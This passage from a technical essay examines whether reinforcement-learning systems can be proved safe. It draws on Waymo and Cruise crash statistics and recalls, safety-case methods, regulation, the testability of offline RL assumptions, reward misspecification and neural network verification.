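*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the billion-mile estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275-million-mile figure does not depend on that distribution, and the 11-billion-mile figure assumes about 99 deaths, enough for the approximation to work. The objection does matter for a much safer fleet. If driverless cars had an 80% lower death rate, the RAND formula would give a requirement of only 177 million miles. That cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

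Strictly, the count also starts again with each software release. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every ten weeks, each release covers 40 million miles. That is plenty for judging injury rates, but 40 million miles without a death would be compatible with a death rate almost seven times the human one.

Testing can expose a bad system much faster than it can show that a good one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and it had only six of the 14 driving skills they looked for. Testing can therefore find faults this common, even though it is too slow to show that deaths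 are rare.

### Crash rates in driverless fleets

Waymo is the only driverless operator that publishes its mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, so nearly all the evidence on crash rates concerns one company. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities:

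| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Three is a small count, but if the benchmark is right, chance alone could hardly explain the difference, and the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

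The figure of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's, but it does not settle the question of deaths. Waymo says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. It also pools results from all its software releases, because analyzing them separately would reduce statistical power. Pooling is common in vehicle safety research, but it can hide one bad release among many good ones.

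Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Driverless operators have had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, even counting the doubtful cases.

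By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its figure to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and left out minor Waymo crashes instead of adjusting for unreported human ones. Waymo's injury rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the other, although the second comparison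 is unfair to Waymo because the 0.67 includes crashes that many people would not report. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often is therefore strong, but the size of the difference is less certain.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 167 driverless crashes from several companies and found that 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, 44% of crashes injured someone, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries.

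Jang's other results don't depend on mileage or occupancy. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This suggests that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead, though sudden braking could also make other drivers hit them more often.

Another criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) makes the same complaint more strongly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already sets a higher standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Crash rates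 are hard to measure against that standard because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

These figures cover a whole service, including detailed sensors, hand-written rules, chosen routes and people who guide the cars remotely, rather than a learned policy alone. They are good evidence that developers can make a driverless service safer than ordinary traffic without a published proof of its safety, but they provide little evidence of how much RL contributed.

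### Cruise and the danger of a fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Teoh and colleagues describe this as one of two crashes that were each enough to shut down a driverless programme. The other was the death of a pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in 2018.

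Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which the car was designed to pull over. The error was in that classification and in the response the designers had chosen for it. No public finding blames a policy learned by RL.

A following-distance rule would not have prevented the dragging, because the collision had already occurred. A shield could have kept the car from moving with a person underneath, but only if the car had detected her. The case is also a problem for the simplex architecture, which relies on engineers having identified a safe fallback. Pulling over is usually a good fallback, but here it injured the person under the car.

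Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Crash research depends heavily on such reports. Jang found that in 18 of 241 crashes with an injury on record, the operator's written account did not mention the injury.

### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, federal officials opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

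Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. It installed a correction on all affected vehicles by 17 November and in December announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

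This case shows why safety needs to be reassessed when software changes. The feature had been harmless until a change elsewhere in the system made it dangerous. Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault, because there were no crashes. Waymo noticed it within weeks by monitoring its cars, which again shows that testing in use can catch a fairly common fault quickly. However, the cars were already passing school buses by then.

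The component that changed may well have been a neural network, since developers often train networks to predict traffic. The filing does not specify this, and it contains no evidence that RL was involved. A shield with the rule "stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in" would probably have prevented this behaviour, because the cars had recognised the bus and were already stopping for it. A proved rule would have been more useful in this incident than in any of the others here.

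Such a rule would still have needed correct information. On 12 January 2026, after the correction, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A shield that relied on the assistant's answer would have let the car pass.

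In November 2026, regulators began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The cause of these later incidents is still under investigation, and the Austin case suggests there may be more than one.

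### The other investigations of 2026

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Regulators are still investigating, and there is no public finding on whether a learned policy chose the car's speed.

The fourth rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, on taking care where visibility is poor, applies to this kind of situation. Suppose a child might appear eight metres ahead, and the car responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². To stop in time, its speed v must satisfy

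0.5v + v²/16 ≤ 8

which gives 8 m/s, or about 18 mph. If the child might appear four metres ahead, the limit is about 5 m/s (11 mph). A proof could ensure that the car obeys whichever limit its designers choose, but someone still has to decide how close a hidden child might be.

In November, California barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that two recalls followed within days. One concerned closed freeway lanes. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important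 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the other covered cars that did not stay stopped when police gave hand signals. Published vehicle counts range from 3,871 to 4,488.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, and it was still developing a correction when it filed that recall. Here too, the public accounts do not identify a learned policy as the cause. Rules about safe distances would not have helped, since a car can enter a closed lane while keeping its distance from everything in it. A shield could have kept cars out if its designers had included a rule against entering closed lanes and the car had recognised the closure. Waymo's favourable crash comparison would not have revealed the fault either, because it excludes freeways.

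### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that combines evidence from road driving, simulations, track tests and proofs, since each covers different dangers. It starts with a claim, such as "this car is safe enough to operate in Phoenix without a driver", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. A proof might support a claim about following distance, but the claim that the car detects motorcycles in the rain would need test results.

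Waymo says it uses its safety case to determine that a system has no "unreasonable risk". The company evaluates each new release against set criteria before deploying it, and later uses crash statistics to check whether the process works. The August 2025 release went into use despite these checks. This shows that a safety case depends on the quality of its list of dangers, but it doesn't discredit safety cases in general.

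Imrie and colleagues adapted an existing method for machine-learning safety cases, AMLAS, to RL components. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the RL component must meet.
2. Express them as requirements for the policy's behaviour.
3. Plan the training and testing, including a verification plan that the developers cannot see.
4. Design the reward, train the policy and run the developers' own tests.
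5. Have a separate team carry out the verification plan.
6. Put the policy into the full system, test it there and keep a log of its errors.

If a policy fails at any stage, the team returns to an earlier one. The original AMLAS method checks fixed datasets at stage 3, but an RL policy generates its own data as it acts, so AMLAS-RL checks the simulator and the training plan instead. It also tests for policies that earn a high reward in an undesirable way.

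The researchers demonstrated the method on the simulated delivery vehicle from the previous section. The vehicle had to keep to its limit of 20 time steps in hazardous zones, reach its destination on at least 60% of missions and hit an obstacle on no more than 10%.

| | Developers' tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
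| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average time in hazardous zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |

The policy passed its developers' tests but missed two of the three requirements when the verification team started it near the obstacle. Averaging over random starts had hidden this weakness. This is a good reason to have a second team look for difficult situations, though the evidence comes from only one policy in a simple simulation.

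The verification team also used model checking, in which a computer calculates the probability of an outcome in a simplified mathematical model. They estimated the model from 5,000 trials and calculated a success rate of 60.4%. The calculation is exact for the model, but the model contains the errors of the trials and leaves out most of what the vehicle senses.

The example has some weaknesses as a safety argument. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 63%, so the developers had not shown that the true rate was at least 60%. The limit on time in hazardous zones applies to every mission, but the reported test results are only averages, which can hide missions that exceed it. The printed formulas for the model checker also swap the codes for hitting the obstacle and reaching the destination, so they require a collision on at least 60% of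 missions. This is probably a misprint, since the reported results make sense, but a correct check of those formulas would have approved a vehicle that hit the obstacle that often.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators of medical devices and automated driving ask for evidence that a developer has identified the risks, tested the product and arranged to monitor it. A mathematical proof can be part of that evidence, but none of the main rules in either field requires one.

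For medical devices that change after approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a predetermined change control plan. A 2022 law created this option, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects, how it will retrain and test the software each time, and what risks the changes carry. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

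A plan for an insulin system might allow monthly retraining within a fixed range of doses if each new policy passes a test on fresh records. The high-confidence tests of Thomas and colleagues would work if the plan also limited the risk that builds up over repeated updates, but the FDA leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and make the systems suitably accurate and robust. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the developer planned and had assessed at the start. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to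 start in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle rules.

The United Nations' vehicle rules, which many countries outside the United States apply, come closest to a mathematical standard. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough and

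time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds before full braking at 6 m/s². With a difference of 10 m/s, the car must avoid any cut-in that leaves more than about 1.2 seconds. This resembles the following-distance formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but manufacturers show that they comply through tests and audits and do not have to prove a theorem. A UN working party agreed a draft of broader rules for automated driving in January 2026, which combine a safety case with audits, tests and monitoring in use.

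The United States has no federal approval process for driverless cars. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and federal regulators can investigate defects and seek recalls. States decide who may operate on their roads, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways. Since 2021, operators have had to report crashes to the federal government, but not mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system is not good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets expand. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require mileage by month and location, which would let anyone calculate crash rates for every company. Reporting the software version as well would allow comparisons between releases.

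## What a proof leaves unproved

Regulators do not require a proof that bounds a policy's harm before anyone deploys it, though the last premise of the argument for guarantees is that there should be one. A theorem about a learned policy has the form "if these assumptions hold, the policy will very probably do at least this well". Before relying on it, a hospital or a car maker has to know that the assumptions hold, that the bound is tight enough to be useful, that the reward measures what people care about, and that the system in use is the one in the theorem.

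### Which assumptions data can test

Theorems about offline RL usually need most of the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Can hospital records test it? | Can driving data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The records cover what a good policy would do | Partly, by counting | Partly, and simulation can fill some gaps |
| The family of value functions contains the right one | Rarely | Rarely, but a simulator can measure a policy's value directly |
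| The next state depends only on the present state and action | Yes, with enough patients | Yes, though sensors miss some things |
| Nothing unrecorded affects both action and outcome | They can sometimes refute it but never confirm it | The same for logs, but developers can also run experiments |
| The world does not change | Only for the past | Only for the past |

**Coverage.** The coefficient C* compares the records with the decisions of the best policy, which nobody knows. Even for a known policy, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call the coefficient "generally inaccessible", because it depends on which states the policy would lead to. If designers have sorted patients into a table of states, they can at least count how often clinicians gave each dose in each state. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark that follows the AI Clinician's procedure,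 allows a dose in a state only if clinicians gave it there some minimum number of times. Many states had doses below that minimum, and the researchers removed some states because every dose was below it. Driving logs have gaps too. As *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, they are unlikely to contain much data on driving a car off a cliff.

Jiang and Xie explain that a pessimistic algorithm doesn't need the value of C*, and that its guarantee holds against any policy the records cover, not just the best one. The records always cover the clinicians' own policy, since it produced them. The algorithm can also calculate a lower bound on the new policy's value. It considers every value function in a chosen family that fits the records well enough, and uses the one that gives the policy the lowest value. A hospital could check this bound before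 deploying the policy, but the bound is valid only if the family contains the right function.

**The right family of functions.** Ordinary prediction doesn't require developers to assume that they chose the right family of functions, because they can measure a program's error on new cases. With 10,000 new images, the measured error rate of any image classifier is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence. A policy that nobody has run can't be tested as easily. Importance sampling needs neither value functions nor the Markov assumption, but the number of records it requires can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Value-based methods avoid that growth by assuming that the family is right.

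Even a very large family of functions can violate the completeness condition that many proofs require. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function can break this condition, because the family must then also contain the updated version of that function. Developers of driving software can avoid the issue by running a policy thousands of times in a simulator and averaging the results, but they then depend on the simulator's accuracy.

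The Markov assumption can be tested with data. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) applies two tests to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The state contained glucose, calories and exercise, and the action was the insulin dose. The table shows how the result depended on the number of hours of history in the state. A small p-value is evidence against the assumption. A policy value of zero would mean perfect glucose control.

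| Hours of history | p-value (the more reliable test) | Estimated value of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0 | −91 |
| 2 | 0.010 | −58 |
| 3 | 0.030 | −64 |
| 4 | 0.240 | −53 |
| 8 | 0.485 | −55 |

A state with only the last hour clearly fails, and the policy that used it had the worst estimated value. The evidence for exactly four hours is much weaker, because a test that finds no violation in six patients doesn't prove there is none, and the estimated values for four and eight hours are almost the same.

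Sometimes no amount of history is enough. A child who has been behind a parked van all along isn't in any earlier camera image. Shi describes a simulated game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and listening reveals the correct door only 85% of the time. With at least 100 recorded games, the test nearly always detected that the player's observations were incomplete, even when they included up to seven steps of history. Hospitals have far more than 100 patients, but their records are much more complicated.

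*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) says that observational data cannot in general verify the assumption that no hidden cause affects both treatment and outcome, but that data from several hospitals can sometimes refute it. Suppose doctors treat frail patients more often but don't record frailty. Among patients whose records look alike, hospitals with frailer patients will then treat a larger share and see a larger share die. Treatment rates and death rates will therefore rise and fall together across hospitals, and the test looks for links of this kind. It assumes that without hidden causes, a hospital's treatment habits would be unrelated to how its patients respond. If well-funded hospitals both treat more patients and nurse them better, that assumption fails and the test could raise a false alarm.

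*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (2026) proposes a test that works on a single dataset, whereas most earlier tests needed data from several settings or some experimental data. Any such test requires further assumptions, so passing it would be encouraging but not conclusive.

Hospitals can make hidden causes less likely by recording more about each patient, but *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this weakens coverage. Suppose doctors treat half of all patients, and each of several independent characteristics occurs in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. With 20 such characteristics, a typical treated patient has 12 of them, and one in six patients with that profile went untreated. With 100 characteristics, a typical treated patient has 60, and only about one in 3,300 such patients went untreated,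 so the algorithm has almost nobody to compare the treated patients with.

**An unchanging world.** *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for whether the best policy changed during the period the records cover. The researchers applied it to a 2018 study in which trainee doctors received activity prompts and may have grown tired of them. They estimated that allowing for such changes would add about 100 steps per person per day in some medical specialties.

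No test on old records can rule out future changes in conditions. Gazi and colleagues expect health technology and behaviour to shift within a few years, so they plan for repeated redeployment. Roads change too, and a policy can alter how people respond to it. A theorem can allow for a limited amount of change, but Zhao warns that a mathematical worst case gives "false comfort" if it excludes the change that happens. In practice, a guarantee is best treated as temporary and checked repeatedly against new data.

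### How large the bounds are

Suppose all the assumptions hold. By the formula given earlier, the best pessimistic algorithm then needs about

N ≈ S C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

recorded transitions to come within ε of the best policy. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is the original source of this result.

A sepsis problem like the AI Clinician's has 750 states. Let γ be 0.99, the value that Sun and Tang used, and let C* be 10. If each four-hour window earns a reward between 0 and 1, a policy's value can range from 0 to 100. An error of 5% of that range means an ε of 5, so

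N ≈ 750 × 10 / (0.01³ × 5²) = 300 million

*Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) obtained about 215,000 sepsis transitions from MIMIC-III, a widely used intensive-care database. That is about 1,400 times too few. With that many, the formula guarantees nothing, because it allows an error of 187 on a scale that ends at 100.

This calculation leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors, which would raise the requirement. The theorem shows that about 300 million transitions are enough even in the worst case, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. Chen and colleagues' matching lower bound covers only errors up to about 0.15 in this example, and its proof uses problems designed to be hard. In those problems, at an error of about 0.15, the two treatments in each state keep a patient in good condition with probabilities of about 99.3% and 98.7%, and the algorithm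 has to work out which treatment is better. It would need fewer records if the treatments differed more.

Designers can also reduce the requirement by simplifying the problem or accepting a larger error:

| Change to the sepsis example | Transitions needed |
|---|---|
| None | 300 million |
| C* of 2 instead of 10 | 60 million |
| Looking 20 decisions ahead instead of 100 (γ = 0.95) | 60 million |
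| 50 patient states instead of 750 | 20 million |
| An error of 20% of the range instead of 5% | 19 million |
| All four | 50,000 |

One hospital's records could supply the amount of data in the last row, at least before multiplying by the missing constant. But sorting sepsis patients into only 50 kinds would group together people who need different treatment, and an error of 20% would allow a policy much worse than the clinicians'.

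Driving logs are much larger, but driving also has many more states. Describing traffic with ten quantities, each at ten levels, gives ten billion states. With the same C*, γ and relative error, the formula gives 4 × 10¹⁵ transitions, over a million times as many as the 2.9 billion decisions in NVIDIA's logs. At ten decisions a second, a γ of 0.99 also gives an effective horizon of only ten seconds.

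Defenders of guarantees can reply that closeness to the best policy is the wrong goal, because a hospital mainly needs to know that a new policy is no worse than its present one. The high-confidence tests described earlier can show this for small changes with about 10,000 records. When coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting only a range for the policy's value. These replies are convincing, but accepting them means giving up on certifying the large improvements that made RL attractive.

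### When the reward leaves something out

A theorem about value concerns only the reward the designers wrote down. Zhao notes that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. Suppose a hospital subtracts one point for each day in hospital and five for each readmission. Sending certain patients home two days early gains two points but raises their readmission rate from 10% to 30%, which loses one point on average. The policy with the highest reward therefore sends them home early. Deaths at home subtract no points, because the hospital's records don't include them. A tighter guarantee would only make the algorithm more certain to find the early-discharge policy.

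The same happened in driving when Waymo's researchers left progress out of their reward. Simulation exposed that omission quickly, but a hospital might take years to notice that deaths are missing from its records.

A proof requires designers to state the reward exactly, so clinicians can check it for omissions before anyone uses the policy. Designers can also add a separate limit on a named harm, as Seldonian algorithms do. Zhao recommends strict rules for the most serious hazards instead of large penalties, because an algorithm can accept a penalty if enough small gains outweigh it. Zhao also wants researchers to vary the weights in the reward. If small changes lead to very different policies, the study has "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". These measures don't help with harms that nobody has thought of.

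### Patients hidden by the average

Suppose 20% of patients die under current care. A new policy lowers this to 18% for nine patients in ten but raises it to 30% for the rest. Overall mortality falls to 19.2%, so the policy could pass a test for improvement even though more patients in the smaller group die.

A hospital can require a guarantee for each group, but that takes more data. If 10,000 patients received the new policy, the Hoeffding bound would put mortality at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95% confidence. If the hospital split them into ten equal groups and wanted 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, each group's margin would be 5.1 points. Zhao warns that a noisy result showing no difference between groups is not evidence that they benefit equally.

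Designers also have to choose which groups the guarantees cover. If the policy harms people with a rare combination of illnesses, separate guarantees for men and women won't reveal it. Repeated decisions can make such harm grow. As Zhao points out, a system that gives one group less care will observe less benefit in that group, which may seem to justify giving it even less.

### Doctors who change the policy

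A theorem about a dosing policy assumes that patients receive the doses the policy recommends. In practice, doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore these recommendations, so the doctor and the software jointly determine what patients receive. In the simulated ward described earlier, doctors rejected 29% of the safe recommendations.

In the two heparin wards, for example, a policy that starts like ward 1 and continues like ward 2 averages 1.62 in-range readings per patient. If doctors in ward 1 accept its first dose, which they already favour, but replace its later adjustments with their own, their patients' average will stay at 1.3. Partial acceptance can also be worse than following either the policy or the doctors' own plan throughout. The policy may give a large first dose because it will cut the rate six hours later. A doctor who accepts the dose but rejects the cut could leave the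 patient with far too much heparin.

A theorem can in principle account for doctors overriding the policy. If their overrides depend only on the patient's state and the recommendation, the patient and doctor together still form an MDP, much as a safety filter can be part of a car's environment. But the hospital would need data on how doctors respond to recommendations, which it can collect only by showing them recommendations. Their trust in the system may also change with experience. Zhao therefore asks researchers to report when doctors can override the policy, how the overrides were analysed, and whether the recommendations affected later training data. A trial directly measures how the policy performs with the doctors' overrides included.

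### Proofs about a trained network

Most systems in use rely on deep networks, which the theory covers poorly. Chen and colleagues say that the statistical theory is considerably less developed for actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value, than for the methods they present. Even theorems that cover large families of functions often assume that the computer can find the best-fitting function. Jiang and Xie note that some of the algorithms in these theorems are difficult to optimise with neural networks.

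Another approach is to prove properties of the trained network, regardless of how it learned. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers proofs that a policy avoids collisions, tolerates noise in its inputs or completes its task.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose it sets an insulin dose from x, the amount by which glucose exceeds its target, which lies between 0 and 2 mmol/L:

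dose = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The designers want to prove that the dose never exceeds 1.5 units. A quick check bounds each part of the dose formula separately. The first part, x, is at most 2, and the second part, which is subtracted from it, is at least 0, so the check shows only that the dose is at most 2. Those two extremes cannot occur together, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at most 1, the dose is x. If x is above 1, the dose is x − (x − 1) = 1. The dose therefore never exceeds 1 unit, which is within the 1.5-unit limit for every possible x.

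In a larger network, each unit of this kind can double the number of cases, so 100 units could require up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Good tools avoid most of these splits, and researchers compare the tools in an annual competition. Eight teams entered the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round again compared tools on speed and on how well they scale (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). According to the survey of RL policies, verification has become harder as those policies have grown.

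Unlike testing, a completed proof covers every input in the chosen range. But proving that a controller never exceeds a maximum dose adds little, because the pump can block any higher dose. Verification is more useful for rules about how the output should change with the input, such as "never raise the dose because glucose has fallen".

A whole course of treatment or a whole trip is harder to verify than a single action, because each action affects the policy's later inputs. The verifier then needs a model of the patient or the traffic, and the uncertainty in that model's predictions can grow at every step. If a car's position is uncertain by 0.1 metres and the uncertainty grows by 5% per step, with ten steps a second, it reaches about 13 metres after ten seconds. Cameras add another difficulty, because nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian.

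Statistical certificates avoid some of these problems by treating the policy as a black box. If a policy completes 3,000 randomly chosen simulated trips without a failure, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, however large its network is. The result applies only to trips chosen in the same way and depends on the simulator. The policy could also still have a rare failure that verification might have found. Steier describes a different kind of certificate for systems that keep learning. After each episode, the algorithm calculates how far its policy could still be from the best one, and a hospital could refuse to deploy the policy until that figure was small enough.

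### What theorems are still good for

A theorem can show which data to collect even when its bound is too loose to certify anything. In the earlier heparin example, a good policy would use one dose ten times as often as it appears in the records, so C* is at least 10. If the hospital randomised enough patients to raise that dose's share of the records from 1% to 5%, this ratio would fall to 2. If no other treatment had a higher ratio, the data requirement would fall by 80%.

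Theorems can also show that a guarantee is impossible. The proof that good coverage and the right family of functions can be insufficient applies to every algorithm, so a team with only those two assumptions should look for better data or more structure in its problem rather than a cleverer general method.

A third use is to compare methods. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with one state and two actions, where the recorded actions were chosen at random. To evaluate a policy that always takes the first action for 20 decisions, importance sampling needs records that match the policy at every decision, and only about one in a million does. But 1,000 records contain about 10,000 examples of the first action, which is plenty for a method that uses the Markov assumption. An average score on a benchmark wouldn't explain this difference or show when to expect it.

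The best reply to the objection about untestable assumptions is to make them true, which designers can sometimes do. If software chooses between two acceptable doses at random and logs the probabilities, no hidden cause can influence the choice, and the importance weights are exact. A high-confidence test can then compare a new policy with current practice without a model of how patients respond. The result still depends on future patients resembling past ones. This method works only for doses that an ethics committee would let a hospital randomise, but for those doses the guarantee has much firmer support than one from ordinary records.

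### The wider dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers disagree in a similar way about AI in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI should provide a model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the modelled effects against the specification. The verifier could prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out with absolute certainty.

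Critics mostly accept that such proofs are possible but doubt that the model would be accurate enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof concerns symbols, and that biology and society are too complex to describe with the necessary precision. Better software for writing proofs would help the verifier, but it would not show that the model or the specification was right.

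Supporters answer that a model can be cautious instead of exact and can include its own uncertainty. The rules for following distance work this way, because engineers need to know only how hard cars can brake, not what every driver will do. But a cautious model of sepsis might rule out every treatment. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many dangerous uses of AI are more like braking than like sepsis.
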